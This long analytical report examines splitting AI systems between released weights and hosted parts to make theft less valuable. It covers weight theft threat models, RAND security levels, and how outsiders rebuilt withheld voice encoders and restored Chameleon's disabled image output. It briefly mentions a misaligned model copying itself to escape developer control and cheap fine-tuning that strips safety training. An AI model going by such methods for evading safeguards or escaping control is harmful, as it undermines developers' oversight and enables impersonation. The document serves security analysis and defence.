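# Splitting AI systems between released parts and hosted services to make theft less valuable

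## What can be held back, and from whom

An owner splits an AI system by releasing one part, either as a download or installed on a phone, and keeping another part on its servers. Anyone who copies the released part still lacks what the owner kept, which might be a few layers of the model, a store of documents or a secret key. In this section, the exposed part is whatever an outsider can copy, whether the owner released it or a thief took it, and the withheld part is the rest. The owner's gain from the split depends on what the exposed part can do alone and how easily someone can replace the withheld part.

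Fireworks AI, a company in San Mateo, California, runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that criminals entered its systems twice in October 2026, the second time through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines. They took billing records, customers' secret access keys and datasets. Two Chinese-language reports add that they also reached some customers' model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, calls these weights "incomplete", while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, calls them "unfinished". An unfinished model has not completed its training but may still run perfectly well. An incomplete model has pieces missing, and how much it is worth to a thief is the open question here.

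### The parts of a system

A language model takes in text as a row of numbers and computes a score for every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large tables of numbers, called matrices, and applies a simple fixed function to the result. In the simplest form, the first layer turns an input x into f(W₁x), where W₁ is its matrix and f is the fixed function, and the second layer turns that into f(W₂f(W₁x)). The numbers in the matrices are called weights. The results passed from layer to layer are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change with each input. Models that handle sound or images usually also have an encoder, which first turns the recording or picture into the internal codes that the rest of the model uses.

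Training a large model from scratch is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Changing an existing model can cost almost nothing. The usual method is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recounts an experiment in which ten hostile examples and less than 20 cents were enough to compromise a model's safety training. Removing a behaviour is easier than teaching a new ability, so 20 cents shouldn't be taken as the cost of rebuilding a missing part, but the gap between that and $78 million leaves a lot of room for cheap repairs. Another shortcut is distillation, which trains one model to copy another by using the other's outputs.

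Ordinary software surrounds the model. Retrieval software looks up documents in a store and adds them to the model's input, so the model can use facts it never learned. Agent software gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which it acts, looks at the result and acts again. Some systems also run inside an enclave, an isolated area of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read.

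### Where the cut can go

Each of these joints is a possible place to cut:

- Between components. The owner publishes a speech model and keeps its audio encoder.
- Between layers. The user's device runs some of the layers and the server runs the others, with activations passing between them (split inference).
- Inside the weight matrices. The owner breaks each matrix into two pieces that give the right answer only together, and keeps the smaller piece.
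- Between model and documents. The model goes out, and the store it looks things up in stays home.
- Between model and tools. The owner hosts the search engine, the laboratory software or the agent software that makes the model useful.
- Between model and safety filter. A separate program on the server screens requests and answers.
- Between weights and key. The weights travel in encrypted or scrambled form, and only the holder of a secret, perhaps locked in an enclave, can run them properly.

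An owner can also delete an ability before publishing the system, or leave out a component and never offer it as a service. Outsiders then get a hollowed release, with no hosted version of the missing function to use.

Withholding the safety filter takes nothing away from a thief, because a model without its filter does more than the whole system, at least for someone with bad intentions. In the other cases in this list, the copied part does less than the whole.

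### Why steal weights at all

Weights are attractive to thieves because they sum up everything that went into training. Reproducing a model takes data, computing power and know-how, but someone who has stolen the weights needs only the architecture (the plan of how the layers fit together) and the computing power to run the model, according to RAND, which put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

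How hard that inference would be is uncertain. In a forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one commenter guessed that turning a bare list of named tables into a working model could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the design contained. The commenter also thought the scenario unrealistic, because a thief who can reach the weights can very likely reach some of the code too. That seems right, and it weakens any split that relies only on keeping the design secret.

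A split hinders some thieves more than others, depending on their motives. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since the original company has more hardware and lower costs. He also doubts that weights alone reveal much about how a laboratory does its research. He is sceptical about sales to another state too, though these might bring $100 million or more. He takes other motives more seriously. A thief might remove the safety training and use the model for weapons work or mass surveillance. A rival state might steal an unreleased model that speeds up AI research and use it to catch up. His list also includes activists who would publish a model on principle, and a misaligned model that copies itself to escape its developer's control.

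The activist's theft fails if the published files do not work. Thwarting the rival state is much harder, because it can use its own engineers and computing power to repair what it stole.

The 2023 leak of Meta's language model LLaMA is the natural baseline, because Meta had withheld no part of the model. In February, the company offered it, weights included, to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan in early March, and copies spread through torrents, a form of file sharing with no central server to shut down. Nobody who downloaded the model had to rebuild missing parts to use it. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quoted a user who by 4 March had the version with 7 billion weights running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single high-end gaming card could supply.

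LLaMA predicted text but had no special training in following instructions, which people wanted. Stanford researchers soon announced Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow them. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that they held back its weights while they talked to Meta. So even in the simplest case on record, outsiders added a missing function within weeks, and Meta could not recall the copies.

### Four adversaries

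The downloader takes what the owner has published. This is legal for an open-weight model, which Gomes defines as one whose trained weights third parties may download, run and adapt. The downloader has unlimited time to inspect the exposed part, measure every activation and fine-tune it as often as the budget allows. This is the simplest test of a split, because the owner has given up the exposed part from the start.

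A thief may instead copy the exposed part from a phone, a customer's machine or a weakly guarded server. The thief is then in much the same technical position as the downloader, but the owner may not know the copy exists. A design that relies on encrypted files or an enclave must also withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

The querier is an adversary who takes no files, but sends questions to the full service and collects the answers, often to distil a model from them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. Splitting the system does not stop the querier, because the service combines the parts to answer every request.

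Real attackers can combine these roles. Someone who has downloaded the exposed part can open an ordinary account with the service and use its answers to train a surrogate model that replaces the missing part. This usually takes far less training than copying the whole system from the answers alone, because the exposed part is already trained. Any evaluation that gives the attacker the exposed part but no account therefore overstates how well the split protects the system.

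The last adversary breaks into the host, where both parts must come together for the system to work. If the same administrator's password opens both, the split achieves nothing, because the intruder just copies two files instead of one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaching each store in a given year. The chance of losing both is 1 percent if the breaches are independent, but 10 percent if one password opens both stores.

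Security layers are hard to make independent. RAND asks for layers that would each hold even if all the others had failed, with two against criminal gangs and eight against the most capable states. The Fireworks case shows how a nominal separation can fail. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how the software company Cursor kept records of its coding agents in its own storage and gave Fireworks a key. By Cursor's account, the attacker used that key to open the storage, then used passwords found there to get a tampered extension onto Cursor's marketplace. Uber, another customer, had built a separate cloud environment for Fireworks. The attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data there without triggering Uber's alerts.

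Even when the withheld part is stored separately, an intruder who controls the running system can call it without copying it, just as the legitimate program does. Some criminals want only this access. 林 links the Fireworks break-in to "LLMjacking", the resale of stolen access to language models, which can cost the victim $100,000 in a day. Splitting the system makes no difference to this trade. The owner can at least cut off stolen access after discovering it, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

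### How to measure a split

Splitting a system makes theft less valuable only to the extent that two conditions both hold. The exposed part must perform much worse alone than the whole system does, and the withheld part must cost a lot to rebuild compared with training the whole system. Rebuilding, or reconstitution, means restoring the withheld part's function by any means other than obtaining the part itself.

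This example uses three imaginary systems and invented figures. Each system cost $100 million to train and solves 80 of 100 test tasks when complete. A thief who successfully rebuilds the missing part gets back to 80.

| Invented system | Tasks the exposed part solves alone | Cost to rebuild the missing part | Saved by a thief who rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $1 million | $99 million |
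| B | 10 | $60 million | $40 million |
| C | 72 | $60 million | $40 million, but few would bother |

Splitting System A reduces the value of a theft by only 1 percent, even though the stolen files are nearly useless on the day of the theft. Testing only those files would therefore make A look well protected. Splitting B reduces the value by 60 percent. C's missing part costs as much to replace as B's, but withholding it makes little difference because the thief can already do 72 of the 80 tasks without it.

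The test tasks have to match what the thief wants. A model that can no longer converse fluently may still write working malware. The comparison should also include models that anyone can download legally. Banerjee points out that if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a couple of months, stolen frontier weights add little, and the same is true of a stolen fragment. The cost of rebuilding may also be much lower for a thief who has learned the right technique. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the theft of techniques and design know-how, which can leak in a brief conversation.

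The share of the weights that the owner holds back is a poor guide to how much protection this gives. When setting limits on how much data may leave a server, RAND warned that a quarter of a model's weights might already give dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of separate "experts", subnetworks of which only a few run for any given token. RAND considered it unclear whether 1 percent would be useful to anyone. Both judgements concern a thief who has only that fraction.

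### What security bodies recommend

RAND's report remains the common reference for protecting weights. It sets out five security levels, the lowest meant to withstand amateur attackers and the highest the priority operations of the most capable states. The recommendations all keep the model whole and aim to hold it in few places with tightly restricted access. From the third level up, the weights sit in a small number of centrally managed locations, and staff reach them only through interfaces that make copying difficult. The fourth level adds hardware that physically limits outgoing data, for example to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, and enclaves that hold the decryption key and release only the model's answers. At the fifth, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network or inside purpose-built tamperproof devices, which did not exist when RAND wrote the report.

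*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the fifth security level, written with security staff from several AI laboratories. It places the most capable models in a "Weight Enclave", which here means an isolated network within one building, not an area of a processor. Its rule on "system partitioning" separates that network from the rest of the company and leaves the model whole inside it. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, private firms cannot reach this level without government help.

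Splitting a model conflicts with limiting outgoing data. Such limits work because a frontier model is very large. If 5 percent of it could leave each year, a full copy would take twenty years to leak out. But if an owner published 99 percent of the weights and guarded the last 1 percent under the same limit, that remainder could leave in about ten weeks, and it would be worth stealing because everyone would already have the rest. Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume that the protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. An owner who splits a model would have to set the limit by the size of the withheld part, but split inference needs bandwidth to send activations across the boundary with every request.

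## Speech and music models released without their audio encoders

An audio encoder is convenient to hold back because it is small and the rest of the model can run without it. It also only has to run once for each new voice, so the owner avoids the constant traffic that split inference needs. Between March 2025 and September 2026, four developers published speech or music models without their audio encoders. Outsiders found some way to work around the missing encoder in all four cases. It is much less certain how well their substitutes work, because detailed measurements exist only for the music model.

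### How a model copies a voice

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, with thousands for every second of sound. Predicting them one at a time would take a large model far too many steps. *Why TTS Models Now Look Like LLMs* (Humeau, 2026; "TTS" stands for text-to-speech) describes the design most laboratories now use. An encoder cuts the recording into short frames and turns each one into a few codes, which are whole numbers from a fixed range. A generator, built much like a language model, predicts the next frame's codes from the earlier ones. A decoder turns the finished codes back into sound. The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder, which Kyutai's *Neural audio codecs* defines as a model that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Developers train the autoencoder before the generator.

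Voxtral TTS, a speech model from the French company Mistral, compresses audio to about 2,140 bits per second. An ordinary MP3 file, Humeau's point of comparison, uses about 200,000. The model works with 12.5 frames per second. According to its technical paper, *Voxtral TTS* (2026), each frame has one "semantic" code with 8,192 possible values, meant to carry what the speaker is saying, and 36 "acoustic" codes with 21 possible values each. The bit rate is therefore 12.5 × (log₂ 8192 + 36 × log₂ 21).

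To copy a voice, the user supplies a few seconds of it. The encoder turns the clip into codes, the software places them before the text to be spoken, and the generator continues in the same voice. Mistral trained the generator to do this on examples that each contained a clip of someone speaking, a new text, and a recording of that text. The generator could only predict the recording well by using the voice in the clip.

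The encoder is needed here only to convert the clip into codes. If the developer has already encoded a willing speaker's recording and releases the codes as a preset voice, the generator and decoder can read any text aloud in that voice without the encoder. A user who wants a different voice can't produce it, because the generator takes codes and the user has only a recording. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the public model, confirms that the presets work but that a request including a reference recording stops with an error about missing encoder weights.

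The generator can still imitate any voice if it is given that voice's codes. Withholding the encoder is therefore a milder step than disabling an ability in the model itself, as Meta did when it disabled image output in Chameleon, its text-and-image model.

### MegaTTS 3

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released MegaTTS 3, a small Chinese and English speech model, in March 2025. It withheld the encoder "for security issues", according to the model's page. Users got the generator, the decoder and a public folder of voices that ByteDance had already encoded as latents, which are lists of decimal numbers that serve the same purpose as Voxtral's whole-number codes. Anyone who needed another voice for academic work could submit a clip of up to 24 seconds to a queue. ByteDance promised to check the clip for safety problems and then add its latents to the folder.

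"Security" here almost certainly referred to the risk of impersonation, not to software flaws. One user, twpc, read it the other way and argued in *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3* that publishing the encoder would let the community find and fix its vulnerabilities. That is a fair argument about bugs, but fixing them would not prevent impersonation, because an encoder that accepts anybody's voice is working as designed. ByteDance does not appear to have replied.

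Using a voice from the folder required both the original recording and its latent file, so every entry paired an input to the withheld encoder with the correct output. ByteDance also planned to publish latents for common speech benchmarks, which would have added many more pairs. The queue, though meant as a safeguard, would also add a pair for each approved clip.

A user called ACoderPassBy then published a working encoder. *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, a public demonstration built on it, seems to date from around July 2025, about four months after ByteDance's release. *MegaTTS3-WaveVAE* bundles the encoder with the rest of the model and includes an installer. It can clone a voice from 3 to 24 seconds of audio.

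It is unclear how ACoderPassBy made the encoder, and no account of the data or computing power used has surfaced. The original release did not include an encoder. mrfakename's mirror of the autoencoder files, in *wavvae*, holds only a configuration file and a 905-megabyte decoder. ACoderPassBy therefore probably trained the encoder from scratch, though outsiders could not easily tell this from a leak of ByteDance's own file.

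There is no quality test either. The demonstration's host calls it "by no means the best voice cloning solution", says it works "pretty well for some specific use-cases" and advises visitors to try several tools. This is one person's impression, but the advice matters for judging the split because it means people who wanted to clone voices already had other options in 2025.

### Kyutai TTS

Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, released Kyutai TTS in July 2025. The model has 1.6 billion weights, speaks English and French, and copies a voice from a ten-second sample. Kyutai withheld the component that reads the sample, which it calls the voice embedding model. It said this was to prevent abuse and ensure that people's voices "are only cloned consensually". Kyutai instead released a repository of preset voices, hundreds of them according to its launch announcement, mostly from existing speech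 datasets. Anyone could donate a recording of their own voice to the collection.

The withheld function was one of the model's strengths. Kyutai measured speaker similarity, or how much the output sounds like the sample, on 15 news articles each in English and French. The complete system scored 77.1 in English and 78.7 in French. The better of two models from ElevenLabs, a commercial voice company, scored 57.4 and 63.8.

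jspaulsen built the replica in *Unmute Encoder* (Unmute is Kyutai's voice assistant, which uses the model). Kyutai had already published a general audio codec called Mimi, including its encoder. jspaulsen left that encoder unchanged and trained a small network on top of it to turn Mimi's output into Kyutai's voice embeddings, using the published voices as training targets. For ten seconds of sound, an embedding has 512 numbers at each of 125 time steps. Mimi's output also has 512 numbers per step, so the new network only had to learn the conversion between the two, which Kyutai had withheld.

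Training ran for 500 steps, or about 83 passes through the data. That is about six batches per pass, so the dataset must have been tiny, presumably the preset voices and little else. jspaulsen doesn't say how much computing power this took, but a run this short on a model of about 100 million weights can't have needed much.

The replica is good evidence that trying to rebuild the encoder took few resources, but the only evidence that it works is a training metric of 0.18, with no explanation of what it measures. After 83 passes over a few hundred voices, the network may have memorised them, so a good score on those voices would be weak evidence that it works on new ones. A better test would be to clone the same speakers Kyutai used and compare the similarity score with Kyutai's 77.1. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

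### Voxtral TTS

Mistral launched Voxtral TTS in March 2026 with part of the system withheld, an omission the press could easily overlook. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI just released a text-to-speech model it says beats ElevenLabs* (2026) reported that Mistral was releasing "the full model weights". Mistral's launch post, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), advertised copying a voice from as little as three seconds of audio, but described the open version as a model "with several reference voices" and did not explain the difference. The download page, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, lists 20 preset voices and directs users who want others to Mistral's hosted studio.

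At a conference a few weeks later, an audience member asked Humeau, who works at Mistral, whether the encoder was open too. He said it was the only missing piece, because "we just didn't want to give everybody the ability to clone any voice". He added that for now Mistral offered voice cloning only as a proprietary service.

So the omission also protected a product, and voice cloning was the best part of it. In blind tests for the technical paper, listeners preferred Voxtral to an ElevenLabs model in 58.3 percent of comparisons with preset voices and 68.4 percent with cloned ones. The safety reason fits a little awkwardly with the documentation for the service, Mistral's *Text to Speech*, where the company invites customers to "clone any voice" from two or three seconds of audio. A hosted service does let the owner log requests and close accounts, which a download doesn't, but this means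 the omission controls who can monitor cloning more than who can do it.

Mistral says the autoencoder has 300 million weights and describes its two halves as symmetric, so the withheld encoder has roughly 150 million of the system's 4.1 billion weights, or under 4 percent.

An article on the site Towards Data Science showed how to do without the encoder. According to the summary in daily.dev's *A guide to voice cloning on Voxtral with a missing encoder*, the author recovered the codes for one recording by trial and correction instead of rebuilding the encoder. The program starts with a guess at the codes, runs them through the released decoder and compares the result with the target recording. Because the decoder's weights are public, the program can calculate which changes to the codes would bring the two closer. It makes those changes and repeats. Codes are whole numbers, which can't move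 by a tiny amount, so the author used a standard approximation that ignores the rounding when calculating the direction of each change.

Computing the codes for eight seconds of audio took about an hour on a consumer Apple computer, which is about 450 times slower than real time. A real encoder would do it almost at once. The output is 100 frames, or 3,700 codes, which take up roughly two kilobytes. The delay would matter to someone who wanted thousands of voices, but it hardly matters for impersonation, because the attacker has to compute the codes only once per victim and can then use them like any preset.

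daily.dev describes the resulting clones as "approximate" and gives no similarity score. The article's author also found that the decoder tolerates small errors in the codes, which helps explain why a rough search gets anywhere at all.

Mistral's model list, *Voxtral TTS*, marks the model as deprecated since October 31, 2026 and recommends a successor. The deprecation does not affect copies that people have already downloaded or any codes they have recovered.

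### MiniMax-Music3 and rec7

The fourth case is MiniMax-Music3, a music model that the Chinese company MiniMax published in 2026. It composes and performs songs of up to five minutes from lyrics and a written description. According to MiniMax's release post, a language model with 8 billion weights predicts one main code per frame, and a second one with 0.6 billion fills in seven finer codes. A renderer and a decoder then produce the sound. During training, a separate tokenizer turned real music into these codes. The release doesn't include the tokenizer, so users can't feed an existing recording to the language model.

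MiniMax appears to have given no reason for withholding the encoder. In arifqai's thread *RVQ encoder* on the model's page (RVQ is the method of building up codes in layers), a user asked whether the encoder would be "released or kept private", and the company does not seem to have answered. The model card's list of limitations, as copied by r3lax in *MiniMax Music 3*, does not mention the missing encoder. MiniMax may not have meant the omission as protection, since everything it advertised runs without the encoder. The model starts from text, and its renderer works from the language models' internal activations rather than from the codes.

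The release does contain a different kind of encoder, which confused people in the thread. SimpleTuner's *MiniMax Music 3 Audio VAE*, a repackaged copy of this encoder, describes it as a continuous autoencoder and warns that it is not the tokenizer. It turns sound into latents that the decoder can use but the language model cannot. *Music3Lab*, an independent toolkit, reports an audit of the released audio file that found no tokenizer or code tables.

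The toolkit's developer then tried to work around the gap, setting pass criteria in advance and publishing the failures. Searching for a recording's latents, much as the Voxtral article did for codes, produced a nearly perfect copy of a one-second clip (correlation 0.997) after about 208 seconds of computing, but this only helps with playback. Attempts to make the model continue an arbitrary recording did worse than simple baselines such as repeating the earlier music, and a network trained to predict the finer codes never predicted a complete set correctly.

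*rec7*, a substitute encoder that was public by early September 2026, got further by estimating a different target, the large language model's hidden states, directly from a recording. Each hidden state is the final list of 4,096 activations that the model computes for a 40-millisecond frame. The released components can compute everything else from these states, including the codes and the input to the renderer. rec7 has about 170 million weights, compared with roughly 11 billion in the released system.

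The builder created the first set of training data using only the model MiniMax had supplied. MiniMax-Music3 generated about 56,000 tracks, and the builder kept the sound, codes and hidden states for each. Each track then served as a training example, with the sound as the input and the hidden states as the correct output. The builder next trained rec7 on about 22,000 files of non-synthetic audio. These files have no true hidden states, so the training instead checked whether the released renderer could reproduce the original recording from rec7's states. The builder doesn't say how much computing power either stage took.

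These are the builder's own measurements:

| Measure | Score | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| Main code exactly right, out of 16,384 | 55.7% | Generated tracks held out of training |
| Similarity to the language model's true states (1 is a perfect match in direction) | 0.88 | Generated tracks |
| How closely the re-rendered song follows the original's content | 0.95 | A dense rock recording |
| Spectral clarity compared with the original | 90% | The same recording |
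| Sharpness of attacks, such as drum hits | 127% | The same recording |
| Energy in the high frequencies, 5–12 kHz | 81–84% | The same recording |

Random guessing would find the main code 0.006 percent of the time, so rec7's 55.7 percent shows that it has learned most of the mapping. The evidence for real music is weaker, because the figures come from one kind of recording and there is no listening test. The 127 percent means that drum hits come out too sharp, and the builder describes the results as a bit bright and "hyped". The builder also says that re-rendered sparse acoustic songs come close to the quality of the model's own output.

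rec7 has one serious weakness, which its builder documents well. Its codes don't look like music to the language model. The test measures surprise in nats, where each extra nat makes a sequence about 2.7 times less probable. The language model's own samples score about 2.1 nats per frame and rec7's codes about 6.2, which makes them roughly 60 times less probable at every frame. The builder warns against using them to fine-tune the language model, after two attempts collapsed into droning. Another encoder, trained to match the states directly, scored between 3.2 and 3.5, so this gap is probably not permanent.

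The missing tokenizer would have let users put a recording through the model and train the language model on real songs. Users can now do the first with rec7, which mostly replaces the tokenizer for making covers of existing songs. But rec7 works badly for training, so anyone who wants to retrain the language model still lacks a good substitute. The builder found that even with usable codes, training on real songs teaches the model composition and phrasing but leaves the singer's voice generic, because the voice lies in the hidden states.

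### Why this cut is weak

The developer trained the missing encoder E and the released decoder D as a pair, so that for almost any recording x, the decoded version D(E(x)) sounds like x. Publishing D therefore lets anyone check a proposed encoding by decoding it and comparing the result with the recording. Without the owner's help, an outsider can use this check to search for the codes of one recording, as the Voxtral article did, or to train a new encoder R on many recordings until D(R(x)) comes close to x each time. The second stage of rec7's training is a version of this encoder training.

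The decoder may turn several sets of codes into almost the same sound, but the generator was trained only on the codes that E produced. A new encoder can therefore produce codes that decode to the right sound but are unlike those the generator was trained on, as happened with rec7.

Sample codes remove much of that freedom, and these releases include many of them. Preset voices are outputs of E, so when the original recordings are also public, as with MegaTTS 3 and Kyutai TTS, each voice provides a known input-output pair for E. Even if a developer kept the recordings private, the generator could produce unlimited new pairs, since everything it makes exists both as codes and as sound. MiniMax-Music3 is the hardest of the four cases in this respect because its release lacks even the tables that give the codes their meaning, yet self-generated tracks were still enough to train on. However,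 generated music is cleaner and more uniform than real recordings, which is presumably why rec7 needed its second stage.

An impersonator doesn't need a faithful copy of E. A few seconds of roughly correct codes may be enough for the generator to continue in a recognisable voice. The expensive part of cloning is the ability to speak any sentence the way a particular person would, and the released generator already has it. These models therefore resemble the invented System A, whose missing part was cheap to rebuild, though none of the four makers has published a training cost to compare with the cost of the repair.

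The best argument for withholding an encoder is that it stops casual misuse. Most people who see vLLM's error message will give up or use a preset, and outsiders seem to have taken about four months to replace the MegaTTS 3 encoder. That delay has some value, particularly for a developer who fears a rush of abuse at launch. But it ends for everyone when one capable person publishes a replacement. The Voxtral method spreads less easily because each new voice takes another hour, and its effect on casual users is probably smaller.

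A developer who wants a stronger split has two unattractive options. One is to host the decoder too, so that attackers can't use it to check a replacement encoder. But then nobody could generate sound offline, and offline use is the main attraction of an open model. The other is to train a generator that can produce only a fixed set of voices and never learns to imitate a sample. A replacement encoder would then have no general imitation ability to unlock, though fine-tuning might add one.

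### Pocket TTS

Kyutai released its next model, Pocket TTS, in January 2026. It has only 100 million weights and runs on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* says that users who run the model on their own machine can clone the voice from any audio sample. This time Kyutai published the cloning weights, but users had to accept its conditions on a form to get them. A separate version without voice cloning needed no form.

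Others soon offered the restricted weights without the form. OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts* is a copy of the English cloning weights, made so that users of OpenEnsemble's software can skip the form. The copy contains a single weights file, and the installer fetches everything else from Kyutai's unrestricted version. Kyutai had chosen the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute the work if they credit its makers. A second copy, lunahr's *Pocket TTS*, also requires no form and repeats Kyutai's ban on cloning a voice without the person's explicit and lawful consent.

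The form was even easier to get around than the missing encoder of Kyutai TTS. jspaulsen had to train a model and may not have ended up with a good clone, while the people who mirrored Pocket TTS copied a file and got exactly what Kyutai had made. A developer can still use a form to record who accepted the terms, which might help in a legal dispute, but the record won't include anyone who downloads from a mirror.

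Pocket TTS also limited what Mistral could achieve by withholding Voxtral's encoder. When Mistral released Voxtral in March 2026, anyone could already clone a voice on a laptop with a free model. Withholding the encoder kept impersonators from making what may have been better clones, at least until someone spent an hour recovering the codes.

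## Capabilities switched off or trained out before release

A developer can also hold back an ability without withholding a separate component. It can alter the weights before publishing them so that the ability stops working, or keep the relevant material out of training so that the ability never forms. A disabled ability is latent, because the weights still contain nearly everything the model needs for it, and an outsider only has to remove whatever blocks it. If the ability never formed, it is absent, and an outsider has to teach it to the model, which takes data and computing power.

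Latent and absent abilities look the same to a user, because the model fails at the task either way. One way to tell them apart is to train the model briefly on a few examples and then test it on questions those examples didn't cover. If it succeeds, most of the knowledge must already have been in the model.

### Chameleon and Anole

Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (June 2024) announced Chameleon, a family of models that handle both text and images. The public versions accepted both but produced only text. In a separate post on the release, Meta said it was "not releasing the Chameleon image generation model" for the time being, and that risks remained even though it had safety-tuned the released models.

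Chameleon handles pictures much as the speech models handle sound. A tokenizer turns each picture into 1,024 codes from a list of 8,192, and the model treats these codes as extra words in its vocabulary. To generate a picture, it would predict 1,024 codes in a row, and a decoder would turn them into an image.

The model picks each token in its last layer, which gives every token i in the vocabulary a score sᵢ = wᵢ · h. Here wᵢ is the layer's row of numbers for that token, and h is the list of activations from the layers below. The probability of token i is then exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). If the rows for the image codes are wrong, the model can't choose a sensible code, no matter how much information about the picture h contains.

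Meta seems to have disabled Chameleon's drawing this way. A team at the Generative AI Research Lab noticed that the public model described photographs well, so the layers that process images had to be working, and the team suspected the last layer. Its ICLR Blogposts article, *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, reports that the last layer's rows for image codes held abnormal values, "as if noise has been added". Meta could hardly have damaged the lower layers instead, because the model also needed them to understand users' images.

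The team published its repaired version, Anole, in July 2024, within weeks of Meta's release. They trained only the rows for the image codes and froze the rest of the model (Chern, Su and colleagues, 2024, *ANOLE*). In the version with 7 billion weights, those rows contain about 34 million weights (about 8,200 rows of 4,096 numbers), roughly half a percent of the model. The training used 5,859 images and took about 30 minutes on eight A100 graphics processors, which would cost around $10 to rent for that time.

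The job was small partly because the lower layers were frozen. This fixes h for each training example, so finding the best rows is a standard statistical problem, logistic regression with many categories, and training can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. Each picture also supplies 1,024 examples, one per code, so 5,859 pictures supply about six million.

But the main reason is that the lower layers could already draw. The team later repeated the repair with four pictures, all of faces, and the model could then draw camels, wine glasses, dogs and valleys. Four pictures of faces can't have taught it what a camel looks like. They also contain at most 4,096 codes, half of the code list, so much of the original information in the rows probably survived the noise.

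More training data barely helped. The team tried 30,000 pictures and then added another 100,000, but the model still struggled to follow instructions. When asked for a city street at night with pedestrians, it drew the street without the people. Retraining all the weights with the original settings produced only stripes. The cheap repair therefore restored what the model had already learned but added very little.

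Chern and colleagues published sample pictures from the repaired model but no scores, and authors tend to choose samples that look good. The team later retrained all the weights with an improved method, and the 7-billion-weight model then scored just over 0.39 on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects named in the prompt. ICLR Blogposts describes this score as comparable to that of the same-sized Chameleon model that Meta never released. Outsiders thus seem to have recovered roughly the capability Meta withheld, though reaching that score took more work than the half-hour repair.

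The image output that Meta withheld soon became unimpressive. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) collected human ratings of several image systems, and Anole scored well below most of them, including GPT-4o and Flux. The sample was small, and much of the gap came from poor image editing. Even in 2024, people could make harmful pictures with free generators such as Stable Diffusion, so disabling Chameleon's image output probably prevented little misuse. It also meant that the public got image output without Meta's safety work. Chern and colleagues warned that they had not trained Anole to avoid harmful images.

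### Erasing something the model has learned

Chameleon's block was crude, and a developer could instead try to erase the knowledge itself. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests but leaves the ability to fulfil them in the weights, which is why it can be so easy to undo.

Unlearning methods go further and try to delete the underlying knowledge after training. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) looked for a method that a developer could apply after a test flagged a dangerous ability. The deletion had to survive an attacker's fine-tuning and leave neighbouring skills intact. The experiments used recalling facts and executing code as harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, and none of the methods tested met all the requirements.

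*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) proposes a better unlearning method, called LOCUS, and measures how quickly the deleted knowledge returns under fine-tuning. On WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, a model treated with an older method was back to 64.5 percent after 100 steps of fine-tuning, while one treated with LOCUS reached 58.4 percent. The paper calls this "substantially suppressed", which seems generous, since the gap is six points and guessing among four answers would score 25 percent.

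Results like these suggest that much unlearned knowledge is still in the model, and that it is harder to reach but can be recovered with a little more training. A developer who wants the knowledge to be absent has a better chance by leaving it out of the training data, though this requires knowing in advance what to exclude.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners took that approach with Evo 2, a model of DNA they released in 2025. Evo 2 works much like a language model, except that its text is the sequence of four chemical letters that make up a genome. Biologists can use it to estimate whether a mutation is harmful, because a change that makes a sequence much less probable under the model often damages the organism. The developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are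 organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. They wanted to publish a research tool that would be of little use for work on dangerous viruses.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested how well the exclusion worked by fine-tuning the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on the kind of data its developers had left out. Before and after fine-tuning, the study measured how well the model predicted viral sequences, the effects of mutations and virulence. Fine-tuning quickly restored some of the excluded knowledge, and sequence prediction also improved on examples not used in the fine-tuning. The study also found signs that the model's activations held some relevant information before fine-tuning.

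Excluding viral genomes from the training data removed less of the model's ability than it seemed to. Viruses reproduce using the machinery of the cells they infect, and their genes follow many of the same rules as their hosts' genes, so a model trained on the hosts' genomes has already learned part of what it needs to model the viruses. The exclusion removed the details specific to viruses, but these were available elsewhere because scientists publish viral genomes in open databases.

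The study measured prediction, and a fine-tuned Evo 2 that predicts viral sequences better can't necessarily design a virus that works. Making one would also take laboratory skills and equipment that downloading the model doesn't provide.

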